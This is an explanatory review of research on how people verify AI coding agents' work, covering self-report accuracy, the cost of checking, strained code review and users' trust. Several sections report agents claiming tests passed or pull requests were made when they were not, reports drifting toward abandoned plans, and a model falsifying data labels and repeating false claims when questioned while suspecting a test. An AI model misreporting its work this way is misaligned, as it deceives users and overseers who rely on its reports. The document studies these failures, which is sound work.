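A person using an agent at home, without an auditor or security team, must rely mostly on the agent's final message to know what it did. People with access to better records often start with that message too, as many participants in the Magentic-UI study did.

All four views on checking depend to some extent on how good the agent's closing message is. If it is accurate and mentions everything important, someone reviewing finished work can read a few lines and stop, but otherwise they start with a wrong picture of the run. Users who take part along the way have a similar problem, because they base each decision partly on what the agent has told them so far. A monitor that reads only the closing message can't notice a deleted feature that the message leaves out, although one that reads the action log can. The same is true of an organisation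 investigating an incident.

### One session and its three records

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how closely agents' stated plans and self-reports matched the action logs in 5,851 coding sessions, which programmers had recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model split most of the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The median session had 59 actions in the log and four claims in the report.

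They sorted every step, action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and executing (including running commands and tests). An invented session about the crash on empty files shows how their measures work.

| Record | Contents | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the function, fix it, write a test for empty files, run the tests | read, write, write, execute |
| Action log | Four file reads, one edit to the function, five more file reads | read (4), write, read (5) |
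| Self-report | "I fixed the crash, added a test for empty files, and all tests pass." | write, write, execute |

The first measure is omission, the share of actions that no claim refers to:

Omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Only the claim about fixing the crash refers to anything in this log, so omission is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The second measure, which the paper calls repair, is drift towards the plan. It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did:

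Drift = LCS(report, plan) ÷ claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ claims

LCS is the length of the longest series of types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. The report's whole series (write, write, execute) appears in the plan, which gives 3/3. The log contains one write and no execute, which gives 1/3. The drift is therefore 3/3 − 1/3, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

If the agent had reported only that it read the function and fixed the crash, the drift would be zero, because both claims fit the plan and the log equally well. Omission would still be 0.8, although nothing in the report would be false.

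### What a short report leaves out

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of what the agents had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 against the real logs, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log.

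These figures are low mostly because the reports are short. The method lets each claim match only one action, so an agent that reports reading all twelve configuration files gets credit for one of them. Four claims can cover at most 7% of a session's 59 actions. This also limits the F1 score, so a report that made four claims about that session and got every one right would score 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14.

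A summary has to leave things out, and users rarely need to know which files an agent opened, but they do need to know if it deleted a feature. Omission counts each of these as one missing action, so a report that lists the file reads but leaves out the deletion could still score well. About 1,150 of the 355,942 actions in these sessions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of those actions that the reports mentioned would be a much better measure of whether people can rely on the reports.

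According to the paper's results section, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher when programmers later changed or removed the agent's code, a statistically significant difference. This contradicts the abstract, which has neither figure depending on whether the session later needed human correction. The abstract is still close to right in practice, because the difference is about one action in a 59-action session. A user couldn't spot a bad session by noticing that its report was less complete.

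### Reports that follow an abandoned plan

The drift measure needs all three records, which 2,327 sessions had. The median drift was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report shifts back towards the plan.

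Some of this correlation comes from how drift is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the plan's series of types also appears in the log. Anything in the report that fits the plan then also fits the log, so drift can't be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log can raise drift by at most one divided by the number of claims. The invented session has two missing steps and three claims, so its score of 0.67 is the highest possible for that session.

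The way drift is calculated makes high scores possible, but not inevitable, when agents leave their plans, so the finding may still be partly real. Pairing each session's plan and log with a report from a different session could test this. If drift still rose with departure from the plan, the correlation would have little to do with how agents write reports.

The measure also compares types of action and ignores what each action did. If the agent in the invented session had also edited an unrelated help page, the log would contain a second write and the drift would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the claim about the new test would still be false.

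Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average, but programmers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had departed further from its plan, so leaving the plan isn't in itself a sign of bad work. The user still needs to know about it, because someone who approved a plan containing a test for empty files will assume the test exists unless the agent tells them otherwise.

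### "All tests pass" with no test run

Asking for more detail can fix an incomplete report but not a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give several examples of false claims from real sessions.

One agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another reported creating pull request 117, a request to merge its changes into the project. Its log showed that it inspected the results of an automated check and read some configuration files, but contained no command to create a pull request. A third reported pushing its changes to the shared server when it had only looked at their status.

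The pull request is easy to check because the user can look for it on the project's page. It might have existed already, in which case the agent was wrong only about having created it in that session. The claim about tests is harder to catch because working code looks the same whether or not anyone has tested it. A user who doesn't rerun the tests may never find out.

How often this happens is unclear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported a claim when fixed rules couldn't settle it. To test the model, they had 99 of these claims coded by hand, with its verdicts hidden. The hand coding marked 36 claims as supported, while the model marked 66. The two agreed on 56% of claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance (kappa = 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

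Where the model disagreed with the hand coding, it also mostly favoured the agent. It marked 37 claims as supported that were unsupported in the hand coding, and only seven the other way round. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

The hand coding rejected 63 of the 99 claims, but that doesn't mean 64% of all agents' claims are false. The sample contained only claims that the rules couldn't place, and the researchers chose it to cover each kind of verdict. Unsupported also doesn't always mean false. One agent reported adding 62 tests, and its log showed a few edits and a commit, which weren't enough to confirm the number or rule it out.

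### What programmers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for places where a programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, it might say a button worked, and the programmer would reply that it still did nothing. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the programmer wanted.

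In over a quarter of the cases of misreporting, the agent had also broken an instruction. It reported that a condition was met when the conversation showed that it wasn't.

The 22.6% is a share of objections, so it doesn't measure what share of reports are false. It leaves out accurate reports, false claims that nobody noticed, and false claims that a programmer noticed and fixed without objecting.

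According to the abstract, inaccurate self-reporting has grown as a share of the problems. This is true across all sessions, but the rise was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. A shift toward command-line sessions could produce the overall rise by itself, because misreporting made up 26.7% of the problems there and 20.4% in editors. If the proportion of problems that came from command-line sessions rose from 10% to 60%, misreporting's overall share would rise from 21% to 24% with no change in either setting. The later months did contain more command-line sessions. Problems of all kinds also became less frequent per user message, so a growing share doesn't mean that agents made more false reports.

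Both studies find that agents claim work they haven't done, but they aren't fully independent evidence of it because they share a data source. All of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

### What AI companies test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, includes two tests of honest reporting. One gives the model coding tasks and checks its final message for misleading statements, such as false claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool, verified something or still had work running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, made such statements about four times as often as Astra.

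In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention that the search tool didn't work. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra failed 1.6% of the time. When OpenAI gave Astra simulated time limits ranging from four minutes to a year, it failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time.

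This is a big improvement, so older findings are a poor guide to the newest models. But OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results don't show how often users will encounter it. The tests also left out an instruction that OpenAI includes in its own products to prevent such behaviour. And the figures are sensitive to the details of the test. In the main part of the card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the search test is ten times Astra's, but by the percentages above it is almost fifty times. OpenAI slightly revised the test after first publishing the card, which may explain the difference.

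A simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's coding tasks comes closer to ordinary work. A monitor raised lower-severity flags on 13.6% of tasks with Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says these flags typically involve behaviour such as overstating confidence or exaggerating success. However, they cover 11 categories of behaviour, some unrelated to reporting, so false reports account for an unknown share of them. The monitor also relied on the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, which makes it weaker evidence of what the agent did.

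Asking an agent whether its report is true doesn't always expose a false one. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as strong evidence of honesty, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

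Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has expanded its own tests to include longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are useful for finding false claims of success because the only honest report is that the agent couldn't do what the user asked.

### What a checkable report would contain

OpenAI says it wants honest reports because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. Its tests imply that an agent should at least avoid claiming actions it didn't take, checks it didn't run, or tools it didn't have or use, and should admit when a missing tool prevented it from doing part of the job.

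An agent could meet this standard and still not mention the feature it deleted. Of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, about 63% described an action and 32% an outcome, but only 5% said what the agent had not done. A report that someone could check would need more than that. For the crash on empty files, it might contain:

- **Outcomes, each with its evidence.** The function now returns an empty list when it opens an empty file. A new test confirms this, and the report links to the command that ran the test and to its output.
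- **Assumptions.** The agent assumed that an empty file should produce an empty list and not an error message.
- **Side effects.** The agent changed one other file and installed nothing.
- **What the agent did not do.** It did not check whether older programs that call the function still work.

The last item would probably help most here, because it shows the user where to look. It is also the easiest to leave out, because nothing in the finished work reveals that a check wasn't done.

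The software around the agent should attach the evidence from the action log, because an agent that falsely claims to have run tests could also supply a false link to a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. In the invented session, the software would find no test command and mark "all tests pass" as unverified. This method would not catch a weak check, such as running only the old tests.

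Some claims, such as that an idea is new, don't describe an action the agent took, so no log can confirm them. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model tends to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work is. In its report, the agent can at most list the earlier work it compared the idea with, so that someone who knows the field can judge.

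Asking an agent to be honest may also help. Anthropic compared techniques for making models truthful and found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best, along with further training on examples that discourage deception. Those experiments didn't test agents' reports on their own work, so the benefit there is uncertain. Users can easily try it by asking the agent at the start to list anything it didn't do or couldn't confirm.

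### A study that would settle it

None of this research measures how often an agent's report on ordinary work contains a false claim that matters or leaves out something important. Measuring that would take a random sample of finished runs, including ones where nobody complained, and the sample should cover research, shopping and office work as well as coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for data from outside coding, but one collection they rejected recorded the agents' actions without anything the agents had written.

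For each run, two people would separately check every claim in the report against the log and the finished work, for example by rerunning the tests, opening the pull request or looking at the shopping basket. Two other people, who hadn't seen the report, would read the log and list what the user ought to know. Comparing their list with the report would separate harmful omissions from harmless ones. If 5% of the reports from 400 runs contained a serious false claim, the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. That range is narrow enough for a user to decide whether to check every report or only some. Researchers would have to repeat the study for new models, because the results changed so much between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

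A second stage would test whether better reports help. Users would review the same runs with either the agent's usual message or a report with evidence attached, without knowing which runs had gone wrong. The researchers would count how many bad runs users accepted and how many good ones they rejected. They would measure users' confidence separately, since a better display can raise it without helping people catch more errors.

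## What checking costs and when it is worth it

Even a user who knew how often an agent's reports were wrong would have to decide whether to check the next one. The decision depends on how long the check takes, how likely it is to find an error, and how much harm a missed error would do. A simple model illustrates how these factors combine, using invented numbers and counting both the checking and the harm in minutes of the user's time.

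| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's work contains an error | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that a check finds the error | 0.5 |
| L | Loss if the user misses the error | 120 |
| r | Cost of repairing an error that the user finds | 20 |
| c | Cost of checking | 8 |
| h | Cost of doing the task oneself | 30 |

The user has three options, with these average costs:

- Delegate without checking: pL
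- Delegate and check: c + p(dr + (1 − d)L)
- Do the task oneself: h

A user who checks always pays c. If there is an error, they either find and repair it or miss it and suffer the full loss. Checking therefore pays when:

pd(L − r) > c

The left side is the chance that there is an error and the check finds it, multiplied by the time saved by catching it. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 minutes, slightly more than the 8 minutes the check takes.

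| Case | No check | Check | Do it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 24 | 22 | 30 |
| Agent makes half as many errors (p = 0.1) | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Missed errors are serious and checking is slow (L = 600, c = 25) | 120 | 87 | 30 |
| Quick look that finds fewer errors (c = 2, d = 0.3) | 24 | 20 | 30 |

Checking is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 16%, so a sensible user stops checking as the agent improves. This saves time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. With an error rate of 20%, checking removes half of the errors and leaves 10% of tasks with one, the same share as with an error rate of 10% and no checking. With an error rate of 15% and no checking, 15% of tasks end with an error, which is more than when the agent was worse but the user checked its work.

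When a missed error loses the user ten hours and a check takes 25 minutes, delegating saves time only if the check finds more than 99% of errors, so the user should do the task themselves. If a monitor cut the checking time back to 8 minutes, the check would still have to find about 85% of errors.

The model leaves out false alarms. If the user also rejects a tenth of the agent's good work and wastes 20 minutes each time, checking takes another 1.6 minutes on average, which removes most of its two-minute advantage. It also leaves out what people learn by checking. Someone who has stopped checking may not notice that the agent gets 30% of a new kind of task wrong. And averages are a better guide to small, frequent losses than to a rare loss that the user could not recover from.

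The formula also assumes that the user makes no mistakes when doing the task and bears the whole loss from a missed error. Suppose a company loses 120 minutes to an error, but the employee who delegated the task loses only 40 of them. By the same formula, the check saves the employee 2 minutes on average and takes 8, so they have no reason to do it.

### Finding the way out of a maze

People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested one of four exits, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so they could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

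Several of the results match parts of the model:

- When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Checking a bigger maze takes more effort, which raises c.
- The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. The researchers expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect.
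- Written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to follow, did not help.
- In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors both quick to check and hard to miss. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent for a correct answer, which raises L, also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

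People would also give up some pay for an easier check. In medium-sized mazes, they valued the highlighted path more than the written directions by about 19% of the reward on offer.

These were low-stakes puzzles, and the highlighted path never hid an error. An agent's trace can hide one. In the Magentic-UI study, for example, a trace listed three items for a pizza order when the cart held two. A quick check of such a trace takes little effort but catches few errors, and the user may not know that. People can weigh effort against benefit sensibly and still check too little because they overestimate d.

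### The shortcuts developers take

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in mid-2025 checked more when more was at stake. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

They found reviewing time-consuming partly because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review again after each fix, since the agent might have changed something else. In the model, these repeat reviews add to the repair time, r. If the 20-minute repair needs three more checks of 8 minutes each, r becomes 44 minutes and the first check is no longer worth doing.

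The developers had four main shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. This misses every departure from the plan, and agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.
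- They skimmed. One developer looked over the list of functions before sharing any code and asked the agent about those that seemed out of place.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers agreed, which doesn't help if both agents make the same mistake.

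Nobody measured how many errors these shortcuts missed. Skimming may still be sensible, since in the model the two-minute look beats the eight-minute check even though it misses 70% of errors. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is harder to defend, because someone who can't check the work may also be unable to judge how much harm an error would do. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

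Developers describe more careful habits in surveys. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of 203 developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, and 56% said they inspected the individual changes. Only 2% said reviewing such code was generally not challenging. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 mentioned. The respondents didn't want constant interruptions, though, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

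In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers work with an agent on a single task. The agent had to write a script that found the right Excel file in a folder and copied its data into a new file. All four engineers paid close attention at the start, and most read the plan carefully. Two looked away while the agent worked, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

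Most of this behaviour is reasonable for a script that someone will use once. Opening the new Excel file takes seconds and would reveal most of the errors that matter, and nobody needs to remember the number of functions. One engineer did notice inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting the agent until the output was right. The risk is greater if a colleague later runs the script on files with a different layout, because a correct result on one set of files is weak evidence that the script will work on the next. Four people doing one task are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

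### Three times the pull requests, half as many reviewers again

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling the number of pull requests they merged, with help from AI. Colleagues normally review a pull request before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

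The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times as many. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so each one had more to read.

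The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

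The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 at the start, there were about 310 at the end. On that scale, the number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved silently. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author, which suggests that reviewers didn't approve them without scrutiny. But the number of changes grew much faster than the time reviewers had for careful review.

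### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If less human review had let more errors through, reverts should have become more common. The researchers also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because more lenient review would also keep it high.

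The revert rate is more useful. If many changes had broken the product immediately, developers would have had to undo many of them. The rate stayed flat, which is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the researchers claim no more than that.

The revert rate doesn't measure how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose 4 in every 100 merged changes used to contain an error that review had missed, and developers later noticed and reverted half of them. If 8 in 100 now contain such an error but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, while the number of unnoticed errors per 100 changes has risen from 2 to 6. Developers might well notice fewer errors if they read less of the code. A security flaw can also go unnoticed for years.

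Developers can also repair a bad change without reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have been for old bugs, but the researchers had no records to check this. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written change, so this is weak evidence too.

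The company could measure missed errors more directly by paying experts to thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes. If the sample included changes with and without human review, comparing the two groups would also give a rough idea of what reviewers had been catching.

### More commits than releases

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and counted their commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases, which make a version of the software available to users, rose far less, by 30% according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose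 moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI can replace human effort only to a limited extent. A standard economic formula shows how tight this limit can be:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI does and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, so the percentages are not the paper's estimates.

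Checking is probably part of the bottleneck, but people also have to decide what to build, fit it into existing products and find users for it. Flat usage may mean that people didn't want more apps, which faster review would not change.

### Six days of research and two rejections

Research can be hard to check because few people know enough to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on using the model.

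The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired their computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no method of that kind could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

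The agents failed to meet the goal, and looking for dishonesty would not have caught this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed the worst ones among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, though it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts thought was nowhere near good enough. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

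The experts may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and other materials so that outsiders can judge. Newer models may also do better.

The model suggests when delegating such work could be worthwhile. Repairing a failed paper may mean doing the research oneself, so r is about the same as h. If the expert also catches every failure, delegating and checking costs c + ph on average, which is less than h when:

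c < (1 − p)h

Suppose an expert would need 60 days to do a piece of research and three days to review an agent's paper on it. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, delegating is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than 5% of the time. At exactly 5%, the expert would review 20 papers on average to find one good one, which would also take 60 days. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, both failures, which is too few to tell whether agents succeed more than 5% of the time. They stopped at two because each paper needs days of work from someone who knows the question well, so testing many more would be slow.

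## How checking shapes what users think an agent can do

Before delegating a task, a user needs some idea of how likely the agent is to succeed. Few users have measured success rates for their own kind of work, so they mostly go by how the agent did on earlier tasks. Their beliefs about the agent therefore depend on how well they checked the results of those tasks.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) notes that people use mental models to explain and predict as well as to describe. A user might see that a program no longer crashes on empty files, attribute the fix to the agent's skill at Python, and predict that the agent can handle a bigger Python job. Even if the fix was perfect, the explanation could be wrong, because the bug may have been easy to fix.

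### How a 70% success rate comes to look like 85%

Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and the user catches half of its errors. Out of 100 tasks, the user sees 15 failures and mistakes the other 15 for good work, so the agent appears to be right 85% of the time. If *a* is the share of tasks the agent gets right and *d* is the share of errors the user catches:

Apparent success rate = a + (1 − a)(1 − d)

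This assumes that the user never rejects good work and never learns of a missed error later. Either would bring the apparent rate down.

The bias varies by task because people can check some kinds of work better than others. The example below compares the same agent on three hypothetical kinds of task.

| Task | Agent is right | User catches | Agent appears right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the user's own expenses | 70% | 90% of errors | 73% |
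| Comparing prices online | 70% | 50% of errors | 85% |
| Summarising research in an unfamiliar field | 70% | 10% of errors | 97% |

The user would conclude that the agent is best at summarising research, when it is equally good at all three. This may partly explain why some of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed trusted agents on subjects they didn't know.

The bias can also lead people to delegate too much. Using the times from the first example in the previous section, delegating to this agent and checking its work would take 29 minutes on average, one minute less than doing the task oneself. A user who believes they catch every error would expect it to take 11 minutes and save 19. They would still be right to keep checking, because the benefit of a check depends on the errors it catches, and they count those correctly. But they could wrongly delegate riskier tasks, where missed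 errors would lose them more time than delegating saves.

Software that checks the agent's work can also change how capable the agent seems. In the test where people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. After a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Someone who sees only the safe result learns how well the agent and the check work together, which doesn't reliably predict what will happen if they turn the check off.

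### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Knowing which tasks an agent gets wrong is more useful than knowing its average accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game set on an assembly line to study how people learn this. In each round, the player saw an object, and an AI suggested whether it was defective. The player could accept the suggestion or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right suggestion earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and the button earned nothing. If the AI was right 80% of the time, always accepting its suggestions also earned nothing on average, so to make money, players had to work out when not to trust it.

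Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as failing on every small circle. Players gradually learnt these rules. One player first learnt to avoid small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and was making far fewer mistakes after about 45 rounds.

Players earned less when the rule was more complicated or the objects had more features. Random errors were a bigger obstacle. In one version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. The share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50% and hardly improved over the game.

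Users of agents have a harder job than these players, who lost money immediately if they accepted a wrong suggestion. A user who accepts a ticket price that an agent invented may never find out it was wrong. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

### Updates that make the team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), players did 150 rounds with an AI called Marvin. Halfway through, some players got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some of them, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players did better than players who got no update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects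 it had previously got right, and they did worse than players who got no update. They had learnt to trust Marvin on those objects and had to learn its errors again.

The researchers measure the compatibility of an update as:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one is right on 85, but on only 72 of the original 80. Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. Accuracy has improved, but the new version makes eight new errors on cases where the user had reason to trust the AI.

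They also trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but its compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be unusually low. Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible and, up to a point, reduced performance only slightly.

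Agents can have both problems, random errors and frequent updates. In their paper on human-agent communication, Bansal and colleagues note that runs can differ even with the model's randomness turned off, because websites and files change.

Because of chance, users need to see many results to learn how often an agent succeeds, even when the agent stays the same. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of its first ten tasks right. After 50 tasks, all checked perfectly, the margin of error on its success rate would still be about 13 percentage points either way. If the company updates the agent during those 50 tasks, results from before the update may no longer reflect how well it performs.

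### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it next stops.

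Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy by users who have learnt where their attention is needed. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Users may also have become complacent. If they miss many errors, a long run of apparent successes will make them trust the agent too much. The higher interruption rate is only weak evidence against this, because people interrupt for many reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, users already had enough help or had changed the requirements.

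Interruptions can also rise while people intervene less overall. Suppose a new user interrupts in 5 of 100 turns and refuses an action at a prompt in another 10, while an experienced user interrupts in 9 and refuses in 2. The experienced user intervenes in 11 turns instead of 15, and interrupts almost twice as often only because they see fewer prompts where they could refuse an action.

Experience may not explain all of the difference. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

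To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would need to know when the agent was actually making mistakes and follow the same users over time.

| Measure | Better-targeted supervision | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors that users stop in time | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Little connection with errors |
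| Share of serious errors found only after the session | Stays level or falls | Rises |

Researchers could collect this data by planting harmless errors, at intervals over several months, in the sessions of people who had agreed to it. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, attention fell within a session, but the test didn't follow people long enough to show the effect of experience. Repeating the February analysis would not be enough either, because in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on several plans. A session without prompts therefore no longer shows that the user chose to do without them.

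Anthropic advises against laws that require people to approve every action, because such laws would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. That advice could be right even if experienced users are complacent, since people who approve actions out of habit aren't supervising well either.

### Good work with nothing to compare it to

People can check every result carefully and still misjudge how much an agent helps. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, with AI tools allowed on some and not others. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

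These developers were well placed to judge the code, but no amount of checking could have shown them how long the same task would have taken without AI.

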